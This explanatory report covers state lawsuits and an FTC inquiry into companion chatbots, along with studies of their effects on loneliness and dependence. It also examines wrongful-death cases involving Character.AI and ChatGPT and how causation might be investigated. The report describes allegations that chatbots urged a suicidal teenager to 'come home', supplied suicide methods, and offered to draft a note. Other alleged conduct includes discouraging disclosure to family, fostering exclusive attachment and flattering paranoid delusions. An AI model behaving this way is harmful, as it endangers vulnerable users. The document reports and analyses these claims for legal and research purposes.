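A Character.AI spokesperson told the Kentucky Lantern in January that users' safety was the company's highest priority and that it had invested heavily in protections for minors. The spokesperson also said the company had been in touch with Attorney General Russell Coleman's office for months and was disappointed that the office had sued. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found neither a formal answer from the company nor a ruling on the allegations.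 The company's bankruptcy in October may affect what Kentucky can collect.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's commentary *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* suggested that Kentucky's case might begin a wave of enforcement. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Moen's survey of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), includes the case. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and broke state laws on consumer protection and children's online safety.

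The eight states rely on their consumer protection laws. Levy reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while appearing agreeable and compassionate. The Kansas Attorney General had warned AI companies, in a letter demanding replies by 30 January 2026, that they might have to answer in Kansas if they had "misrepresented or exaggerated the safety" of their products.

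States had already succeeded with this kind of claim. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. By contrast, Moen found that as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI also said ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, and under-18s need a parent's permission. It said nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.

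These replies deserve the same scrutiny as the original claims. A rule that teenagers need permission does not show that they asked for it. The nine in ten may include teenagers who also use ChatGPT for emotional support, since one person can use it for both homework and comfort. The protections may be real, but the version for teenagers dates only from August 2026, so it cannot show whether earlier safety statements were accurate.

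### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC has so far studied companion chatbots more than it has enforced the law against their makers. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). Replika's maker was not among them, despite the complaint eight months earlier. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they enforce their age limits, and what they tell users and parents about the intended audience and the risks. The answers could provide evidence, which outsiders usually lack, of what each company knew when it made its claims.

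The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so receiving one was not an accusation. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that such studies usually take about five years, but he expected to publish this one "sometime next year". The companies were cooperating and had begun to send data. Miller and Swift (2026) report in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* that the findings will also guide the agency's enforcement.

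The study focuses on children and teenagers. In February 2026 the leaders of the Senate's committee on ageing, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), wrote to Ferguson about the effects of chatbots on older people and people with disabilities. Their concern is also relevant to the test for deception, because a notice that is clear to most adults may not be clear to someone with dementia, and a company that markets a companion to such people must account for that.

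The FTC has since begun a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over the risks of the most advanced AI models, not companionship in particular. CBS News reported the investigation on 30 September (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

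## Measuring what companion chatbots do to their users

Companies that advertise companions as good for lonely people need scientific evidence for the claim, as do critics who say that companions make people lonelier. Researchers have run experiments lasting one session and trials lasting several weeks, surveyed the same users a year apart, and analysed millions of Reddit posts. Talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for a while, but the longer trials have found little average effect in either direction. The heaviest users tend to fare worse, which may be a result of their use or a reason for it.

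### What researchers measure

Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have less contact or closeness with others than they want. People taking the UCLA Loneliness Scale rate how often they have feelings such as being "no longer close to anyone". One pleasant chat can change how someone says they feel right now, but answers about the past two weeks change more slowly.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that the user finds hard to reduce and that interferes with other parts of life. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) studies a broader outcome, problematic use, which covers any use of AI that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. Long hours alone don't meet either definition. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening but easily gives it up on holiday is a heavy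 user but not a dependent one.

Researchers usually measure time with other people by asking participants to estimate it, so the answers depend on memory. Well-being scores combine several measures, and the choice of measures affects the results. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support from others. Three of these six topics concern relationships, so people who see their friends often will tend to score higher almost by definition.

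### Relief after a single conversation

In a one-session experiment, researchers randomly assign people to chat with a companion chatbot or do something else, then compare how the groups feel. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the activity. Earlier evidence came mostly from interviews with people who had chosen to keep using companion apps.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) used this design in the experiments where a companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube or a journal did. The companion also did better than a task-focused AI assistant. The result is notable because earlier reviews had found no reliable benefit from robot pets or some other technologies.

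Such an experiment shows cause and effect, but only for feelings measured minutes later. The relief did not build up from day to day, so a user could feel better every evening and still be just as lonely at the end of the month.

### Trials lasting several weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to talk to Replika or play *The New York Times*'s word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups typed alone on a device, sent in screenshots to prove they had done the task, and earned the same pay. The comparison therefore separates the effects of talking to a companion from those of having a new daily routine.

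Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's social life), or in how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with groups of 78 and 77, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). Replika could have had a smaller average effect that the trial missed.

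The groups did differ on one measure, the desire for company, support or someone to talk to. On days 7 and 14 the Replika group scored about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the word-game group. The gap was gone by day 21. The chats may have made people keener to see their friends, or left them wanting something Replika could not give. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested several outcomes on several dates.

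Participants who saw Replika as more human-like reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting connection leads people to see the chatbot as human-like, which then strengthens its social effects. Participants were not randomly assigned to see Replika as human-like, so the trial cannot confirm this sequence. Those who did see it that way did not score differently on the separate measure of social health. In the word-game group, participants who attributed something like a mind to the games also reported more social impact, so part of the pattern may reflect a tendency to give high ratings.

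Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey about whether they had kept using Replika or playing the word games without being paid. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the word games. Word games are a sensible benchmark because many people play them daily without anyone calling it dependence. But a survey of this size would reliably detect only a large gap, such as 20% continuing in one group and 43% in the other, so finding no difference would only weakly support the prediction.

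A larger trial, run with OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, for about five minutes a day. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the current version of the paper, they report no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

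Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more also had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, because nobody was assigned to heavy use, but news reports can easily mistake it for a result of the experiment. Suppose a participant's partner leaves in the second week. By the fourth week, that person will probably be lonelier and chatting more, even if the chatbot has had no effect. Heavy use may also do harm, and the correlation cannot separate the two explanations. The random assignment also cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it, because every group used it.

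Shi and colleagues report a less reassuring result from the same trial. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Because topics were assigned at random, the difference between personal and non-personal conversations is better evidence of cause than the correlation with heavy use. It shows that confiding in an AI can make people more willing to do so again. It is unclear whether they then confide less in friends, since people do not always act on a stated preference and the trial found no significant effect on socialising. Preferences might change before behaviour does, and four weeks would then be too short to see the consequences.

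In a five-week trial in 2024, 89 adults were asked to talk to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Pi about stress, personal struggles and similar subjects for at least ten minutes a day, while a comparison group of 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group grew more attached to the AI but no more dependent on it. When Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of these people a year later, they found no significant differences between the groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. Before that correction, the first group was slightly lonelier. The comparison group was also free to use chatbots, which would have made any real effect harder to see.

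### Following users for a year

A survey that questions the same people more than once can test which change came earlier. In its simplest form, the researcher estimates two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness

If b is positive, heavy users became lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonely people went on to use chatbots more. Both can be true, in which case loneliness and use reinforce each other. But something the survey did not measure, such as a move to a new city, could produce either pattern.

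In a 2026 paper in *Psychological Science*, Folk and Dunn examined whether companion chatbot use or loneliness comes first. Zhang and colleagues group the paper with studies that link companion use to greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less social contact offline.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Continued use was associated with lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the start.

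The effect through continued use was small. For each additional standard deviation of engagement at the start, well-being a year later was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through this route. On the survey's life-satisfaction question, that would be at most about a twentieth of a point. A small average effect can still matter across millions of people, or if a few people account for most of it.

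The researchers propose that time with a chatbot displaces time with people. More engaged users reported spending less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. In the abstract, the researchers attribute the link between chatbot use and well-being mainly to this loss of contact, but by their estimates it accounts for only about 30% of the link. The rest was not statistically significant, though this does not show that it is zero.

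The survey also measured in-person contact only once, at the same time as later chatbot use and well-being. A user whose friends had moved away might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because their accounts on the recruitment site were no longer active. Those who did return had started with lower well-being but less intensive use than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only for those they had measured.

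Suh and colleagues measured early signs of problematic AI use on a five-point scale. Adults who had wanted AI for company or escape scored about half a point higher a year later than those who had not. Even people who mainly wanted help with tasks scored higher if they felt that motive strongly. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for more of the link between motives and scores than frequency of use did. For those seeking company, it accounted for 77% of the link, compared with 22% for frequency.

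A company that looks only at hours of use could therefore miss people at risk. But the 77% is probably too high. The researchers based their measure of problematic use on a scale that covers turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which overlaps with using AI to manage feelings. They also measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which developed first. Problematic use was uncommon, with only seven of the 114 people scoring above the middle of the problematic-use scale.

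### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare a companion with.

| Comparison | Pattern of use | Effect of the companion on loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, a journal or a task-based assistant | One session | More relief |
| A human stranger | One session | About as much relief |
| No programme | Six weeks | Lower loneliness |
| Word games | Daily for 21 days | No significant difference |
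| A randomly chosen human peer | Daily texting | Less relief |

The comparison with no programme comes from the study of college students using a wellness app, which De Freitas reviews together with the texting study. Companions generally look better when compared with weaker alternatives. The comparison with no programme is relevant to a person who would otherwise spend the evening alone. A university deciding whether to buy an app or pair students up needs the comparison with a peer. Comparing companions with word games helps show whether the conversation itself contributes anything.

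Findings also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with a general-purpose assistant. They sorted these users into five types by how useful the users found the AI, how close they felt to it, whether they found the exchanges enriching and how capable of feeling they thought it was.

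| Type of user | Share | Feeling connected and cared for | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as an object | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Practical and disengaged | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Practical and neutral | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Casually intimate | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Closely bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

A user's type accounted for 34% of the variation in feeling connected but only 4% in loneliness. The connection questions were about how the AI itself affected those feelings, so people who felt close to their AI were likely to score well. Loneliness also depends on the rest of a person's life, which a chatbot may do less to change. Even the closely bonded users were ambivalent about whether the AI could feel, which suggests that reminding people they are talking to software will not necessarily weaken the bond.

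The closely bonded users were the least lonely, whereas Zhang and colleagues' most engaged users tended to have lower well-being. Both results can be true. Sahandi and Banks questioned people only once, so their closely bonded group may consist of people for whom companion chatbots happen to work well, or who were never very lonely. They also grouped people by the quality of the relationship, and a person can feel close to a chatbot after an hour a week or use one all night without enjoying it.

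### When a companion changes or disappears

Researchers could hardly take away someone's long-term companion chatbot as an experiment, but companies remove or change these chatbots for their own reasons. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models, message limits and bans on particular kinds of conversation. Safety or compliance with rules was the reason for half of them.

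For 19 of the events, the researchers collected about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software labelled each one for signs of distress such as anxiety or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then fitted a model that, in simplified form, is

distress on day t = baseline + β·t + controls + D·(θ + ψ·t)

Here β is the trend before the change, and D is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. θ is the sudden jump, and ψ is the change in the trend. The controls are posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which help remove the effects of unrelated news.

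On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when the change took effect, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 2% of posts were labelled suicidal before the change, about 2.2% would be afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise in the odds. After its initial rise, stress declined at a rate that would erase the increase in about two weeks.

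When a change removed or restricted something that had sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than after other changes (plausible range 10% to 91%). Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or keep using the earlier model. The company offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases.

When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users could still open the app and talk to the same companion, but the company had ended a form of intimacy without warning and gave no help with the change. De Freitas reviews research in which this removal produced more sadness, and more talk of having lost the companion entirely, than the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and said they would mourn only a beloved pet more. They did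 not expect to be much more disappointed than they would be over a favourite app or car, so the reaction seems closer to grief than to a customer's annoyance.

Companies can reduce the distress. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced the feeling of loss when an immersive AI interaction ended, especially for people who were more attached. The companion app Soulmate gave users about a week's notice before it shut down, but most of the 58 users in a study of the shutdown still found it a painful loss, and many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. A week may be too short, or notice may help little when users can't take anything from the app with them.

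Reddit data cover far more people than a trial and capture what they write unprompted. But the software labels words, so it might label a user who writes that an update "killed" a companion as someone in danger. People who post about their companions are probably more attached than most users. The researchers also included most changes only if users had visibly objected, so the average change in the study looks worse than a routine update. The results describe a community's posts and do not show how many individuals became ill.

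### How a trial can miss rare harm

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 90 people to Replika. If a companion seriously harmed 2% of its users, a group of that size would include about two harmed people on average, with a 16% chance of including none. Twelve of the 90 left before the end, and the analysis covered only those who finished, so any harmed people among the twelve would not appear in the results.

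Even if both stayed, the average would hardly move. If 2% of a group are harmed and each one's well-being falls by two standard deviations, a very large drop, the group's average falls by only 0.04 standard deviations. A trial with 90 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about 0.42, roughly ten times as large. Detecting 0.04 would take about 9,800 people per group. And if everyone else gained just 0.04 from pleasant conversation, even a perfect measurement would show an average effect of about zero.

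| Share of users seriously harmed | Expected number among 90 people | Chance that the group contains none | Number among 12 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 16% | 240,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.18 | 84% | 24,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.018 | 98% | 2,400 |

These rates are invented, and the last column uses Character.AI's monthly audience. A trial that found no average effect is compatible with every row, and also with no serious harm. It is still useful because it makes a large average effect unlikely among adults like its participants.

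Researchers can do better by counting serious events instead of averaging questionnaire scores. If such events happened to 1% of people without a companion and 3% of people with one, a trial with about 770 people per group would usually detect the difference. The count would have to include people who dropped out. That trial would be too small for rarer harms, so researchers would need to link the records of very large numbers of users to what later happened to them. Chat logs alone can reveal a dangerous conversation, but they seldom show what the user did afterward.

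### Minors and people in crisis

The longer studies described above that recruited individual participants all used adults or college students. Of the 114 people in Suh and colleagues' follow-up, only three were under 26. Older participants reported more problematic use, but the sample included too few young people to show that they are at lower risk. De Freitas suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable to a companion that acts needy, because their sensitivity to other people develops before their impulse control.

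Trials also tend to miss people in crisis, even when they are eligible, because someone in acute distress is unlikely to sign up for three weeks of daily tasks and screenshots. Surveys lose such people over time too. In the 2024 trial, 74% of those who did not return a year later had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

Participants' use may also differ from ordinary use. Guingrich and Graziano asked people to chat for at least ten minutes a day, while active Character.AI users average about two hours. As a security precaution, the researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which discouraged conversations in which a vulnerable person might receive help or come to harm.

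There is little direct evidence on minors. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes research on teenage students, who were more likely to seek support from a chatbot when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or needed to confide in someone. Those who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time. This is reason to doubt that social use makes the average teenager lonelier, but it does not rule out harm to a few.

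Some research describes what happens when children lose a companion. Moxie was a talking robot for children aged five to ten, including autistic and other neurodivergent children. Do and colleagues cite a case study that recorded emotional distress in families after its maker announced that it would shut down. They also cite research in which some users found Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s highly distressing. Neither finding shows that these children would have been better off keeping the product.

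The evidence that companion chatbots help people in crisis comes mainly from users' own accounts. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. Such accounts deserve weight, but a survey can't include anyone who died. The evidence of harm comes largely from simulated users and from individual cases, including deaths that led families to sue.

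## Investigating a death or serious injury: what happened and what caused it

Research trials and surveys describe groups of users, so they cannot establish why one person died. To establish that, lawyers, experts and juries need the person's conversations with the chatbot, details of the version they used, and information about the rest of their life. The three cases below are among the best documented. One settled before trial and the others are still in court, so much of what follows is allegation.

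### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, when he was 14. The fullest official account is the *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it took the allegations of his mother, Megan Garcia, as true.

Garcia alleges that Sewell mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, using invented identities, and that some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. She alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one character, whom he felt he had fallen in love with. He spent more time alone and left a school basketball team. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder but did not know about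 the app, and attributed his problems to social media.

On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and told the character that he loved her and would come home to her. When he asked what would happen if he came home at once, the character asked him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

In a love story, "home" could mean a reunion. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, say that Sewell had earlier expressed suicidal thoughts to a character, and that the app activated no meaningful safeguards and steered him back to the subject of suicide. Someone who had read that earlier exchange would probably have understood the final messages as a warning, but the exchange may no longer have been in the model's context window. Character.AI's maker argued that it owed Sewell no duty of care. The parties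 settled in January 2026, before any court had tested the evidence.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, used ChatGPT for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. His parents, Matthew and Maria, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within months.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI tells ChatGPT to let users who discuss suicide feel heard and not to leave the conversation | The Raines allege that this replaced outright refusal |
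| September 2024 | Adam starts using ChatGPT regularly | Alleged |
| Late 2024 | He writes about loneliness, anxiety and suicide | Alleged, though OpenAI also cites his disclosures of suicidal thoughts |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI takes suicide and self-harm off its list of banned content and tells ChatGPT to "take extra care" | Alleged |
| March 2025 | He spends an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT | Alleged |
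| 11 April 2025 | He dies by suicide, hours after a last conversation | The death is agreed, ChatGPT's role disputed |
| 26 August 2025 | His parents sue, and OpenAI writes that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations | OpenAI's own statement |

The most serious allegations concern ChatGPT's replies in Adam's last weeks. The Raines allege that it gave him technical information about ways to die and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would try to stop him, it allegedly urged him not to. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

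### Stein-Erik Soelberg and ChatGPT

Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports a further allegation that when he mentioned shop workers and delivery drivers, the chatbot portrayed them as enemies. The Decoder, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the chatbot interpreted receipts as coded messages.

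The estate also alleges that OpenAI refuses to hand over the full chat logs. Without them, outsiders cannot tell what Soelberg already believed when he began the chats, or how often ChatGPT disagreed with him. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a parallel suit over the two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

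Many of the other claims also involve adults. In February 2026, a San Francisco court grouped 12 cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

### How the kind of product affects the case

Sewell used a role-play platform, where the fictional relationship was the attraction from the start. To understand his conversations, an investigator would need the character instructions, the name of whoever wrote them, and the identity Sewell had given himself in the story. Adam and Soelberg used a general-purpose assistant with no character written by an outside author, so their cases depend on OpenAI's own rules, training and memory features, and on how they went from using the assistant for ordinary tasks to confiding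 in it.

The alleged harm also took different forms. Sewell's last exchange was affectionate and contained no dangerous information, so a filter for such information would not have blocked it. Adam's conversations allegedly contained a lot of it. His parents point out that ChatGPT could refuse requests for copyrighted text, and argue that OpenAI could have made it refuse requests for dangerous information just as firmly. In Soelberg's case, a filter would have had to detect that the chatbot was agreeing with a false belief, which is harder because such a reply can be polite and mention no banned subject.

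An assistant can still encourage users to become attached to it. After Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam chose to show, while it had "seen it all".

### Building a timeline

| Record | What it can establish | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat logs | Who raised each subject, and what came before and after | Deleted chats, other accounts, replies the user rejected |
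| Product version | Which model, rules and filters applied that day | Gradual releases that reached users on different dates |
| Settings | Memory, stated age, parental controls | When each setting changed |
| Time of use | Long sessions, late nights, sudden increases | Time zones, and hours when the app was open but idle |
| Safety flags | What the system detected and how it responded | Whether the scores date from the time |
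| Medical history | Illness and treatment before and during use | Whether doctors knew about the chatbot |
| Other stresses | Bereavement, trouble at school, conflict at home | Friends' accounts, other apps and websites |

Getting the chat logs can be the first obstacle. Adam's parents searched his devices after he died and spent 10 days reading his messages, according to The Independent. Other claimants have to go to court for the logs. A judge gave OpenAI until 17 April 2026 to hand a man's logs to lawyers for a woman who said he was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

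Basic dates need checking. Adam opened a paid account at the beginning of 2024, according to *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025), but his parents date his regular use from September 2024. OpenAI refers to roughly nine months of use, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, which would mean he started around July 2024. These dates may all be accurate if he used the account only occasionally at first. The start date matters because OpenAI says his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. Official documents also contain errors, such as the order in Garcia's case, which dates Sewell's last messages to February 2025, four months after she sued over his death.

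Numbers can also change meaning as people repeat them. *ChatGPT killed my son* states that Adam sent more than 650 messages a day, but his parents allege that he and ChatGPT exchanged that many in total. If each of his messages got one reply, he sent about 325 a day, which fits his parents' other figure of more than 300 chats a day.

The relevance of a piece of evidence can depend on which version of the product was in use at the time. The Raines support their claim that ChatGPT flattered Adam by quoting OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the update of 25 April 2025, released two weeks after he died. Earlier versions may also have been sycophantic, but that admission does not prove it. The Raines also argue that the system had months of context about Adam, yet until April 2025 ChatGPT's memory relied mainly on saved notes,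 so an investigator would have to find out what text the model received in each conversation.

An investigator should also read the company's rules for the chatbot, not just descriptions of them. The Raines say in one place that OpenAI's May 2024 rules replaced refusal with continued engagement, and in another that the rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests but also to assume that users meant well. Reading the rules would show what OpenAI wrote, though not how closely the model followed it.

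The Raines link the February 2025 rule change to a rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and to a tenfold rise in messages containing self-harm language. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also rose about tenfold, so the share of his messages about self-harm may have stayed the same. The rule change could have drawn him in, or he could have been getting worse for other reasons and writing more about everything.

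Investigators could test the explanation by replaying the conversation. They would give the archived model the text it had received at a particular point and generate many replies under the old rules and many under the new ones. If the dangerous reply appeared often under the new rules and rarely under the old, that would be good evidence that the change mattered. The test works only if OpenAI kept the exact version of the model, and it covers only one reply at a time, because Adam might have answered a different reply differently.

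The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. A company that acted only on scores above 90% would have ignored 94% of the flagged messages, but counting flags over time would have shown a rise from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. The last image he uploaded, which his parents regard as unmistakable, scored 0%. An investigator should establish whether the system produced these scores at the time, as the Raines allege. If someone instead ran the saved messages through OpenAI's moderation tool later, the scores would show what the tool could detect but not what OpenAI knew.

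Medical records also have gaps. Sewell's therapist had never heard of the app, so the therapist's notes don't rule it out as a cause. Taking away his phone may also have contributed, either as an ordinary family conflict or because it separated him from the character. Adam told ChatGPT that his grandmother and his dog had recently died. Neither his friends nor his mother, a social worker and therapist, had noticed a decline.

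### How excerpts can mislead

Suppose a chatbot answers a suicidal message with a crisis line number, and an hour later tells the same user that nobody else understands them. The family could quote the later reply, and the company could quote the earlier one. Both quotations would be accurate, but a jury would need the whole conversation to judge which reply influenced the user more.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the Raines' original complaint used "selective portions" of Adam's chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December 2025 it reported that the family wanted only part of that material to stay sealed, which makes it harder to argue that the family is hiding the context.

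Totals can mislead as much as quotations. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A Washington Post analysis of his account data, reported in The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, counted 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one method. The counts of referrals and warnings need not conflict, since advice to talk to a relative is a referral but may not count as a warning. Even if 100 referrals had each answered a different flagged message, they would have covered only about 27% of the 377.

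The Raines' own counts have the same weakness. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Chatbots usually write longer messages than their users, and the US crisis line has "suicide" in its name, so replies offering help would have increased the total. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died, told reporters that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. That total does not show whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced those ideas.

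A fairer method is to define in advance what counts as a risky message, find every one in the log, and have reviewers label the chatbot's replies without knowing which side hired them. They should record whether each reply encouraged the user, offered help, did both or neither, and what the user did next. Reviewers should also read the surrounding conversation, because the labels can still miss the influence of one unusually powerful reply.

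### Could the product cause this harm, and did it?

A claimant has to prove that causation is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. General causation means that a product can cause a certain kind of harm, while specific causation means that it caused this person's harm.

The evidence the Raines need to prove general causation depends on their theory. Few jurors would need a statistical study to believe that encouragement and technical help can influence a suicidal teenager. The Raines would need expert evidence for the broader theory that memory, flattery and constant availability can make a healthy person dependent and then suicidal. OpenAI's tests help with the first, narrower theory. According to figures the Raines take from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations of several turns.

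In cases about drugs and chemicals, experts sometimes use population studies to connect general with specific causation. If users have r times the risk of similar people who do not use the product, and the product is responsible for the difference, then

share of users' cases that the product caused = (r − 1) / r

If a product triples the risk of a harm, it caused two-thirds of the cases among its users. If it raises the risk by half, it caused one-third. The share passes one-half only when the risk more than doubles, which is why some courts have treated a doubled risk as important. The trials and surveys of companion chatbots do not show how much the products change the risk of suicide.

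Adam's lawyers will therefore depend on evidence about him. An expert would list the plausible causes of his death, including earlier suicidal thoughts, bereavement and ChatGPT, and examine when each appeared and what followed. The expert does not have to rule out every cause other than ChatGPT, because several causes can act together.

### "But for" and "substantial factor"

Under the "but for" test, the question is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. Matthew Raine said his son Adam would be alive "but for ChatGPT", but courts usually compare the product Adam used with the same product without the alleged defect, rather than with a world without ChatGPT. The answer therefore depends on which defect his parents prove.

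| Change to ChatGPT | How it might have saved Adam | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing all technical help | He would have had less information and reassurance | He might have found the information elsewhere |
| Encouraging him to let his family find out | His parents might have learned of the danger in time | He told ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help |
| Ending chats after repeated flags | He might have turned to a person | He might have felt abandoned or opened another chatbot |
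| Alerting a parent | His mother could have acted | OpenAI had no such feature, so the Raines must show that it should have |

The Raines' best evidence on this test is the exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted someone to stop him. It suggests that he was still undecided, and that a different reply might have led his family to discover the danger. A jury would need to know what else ChatGPT wrote that day and how long before his death the exchange took place.

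California juries usually decide causation under the "substantial factor" test. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which is the "but for" requirement. The main exception is when two causes were each enough on their own to produce the harm, because otherwise each wrongdoer could escape liability by blaming the other.

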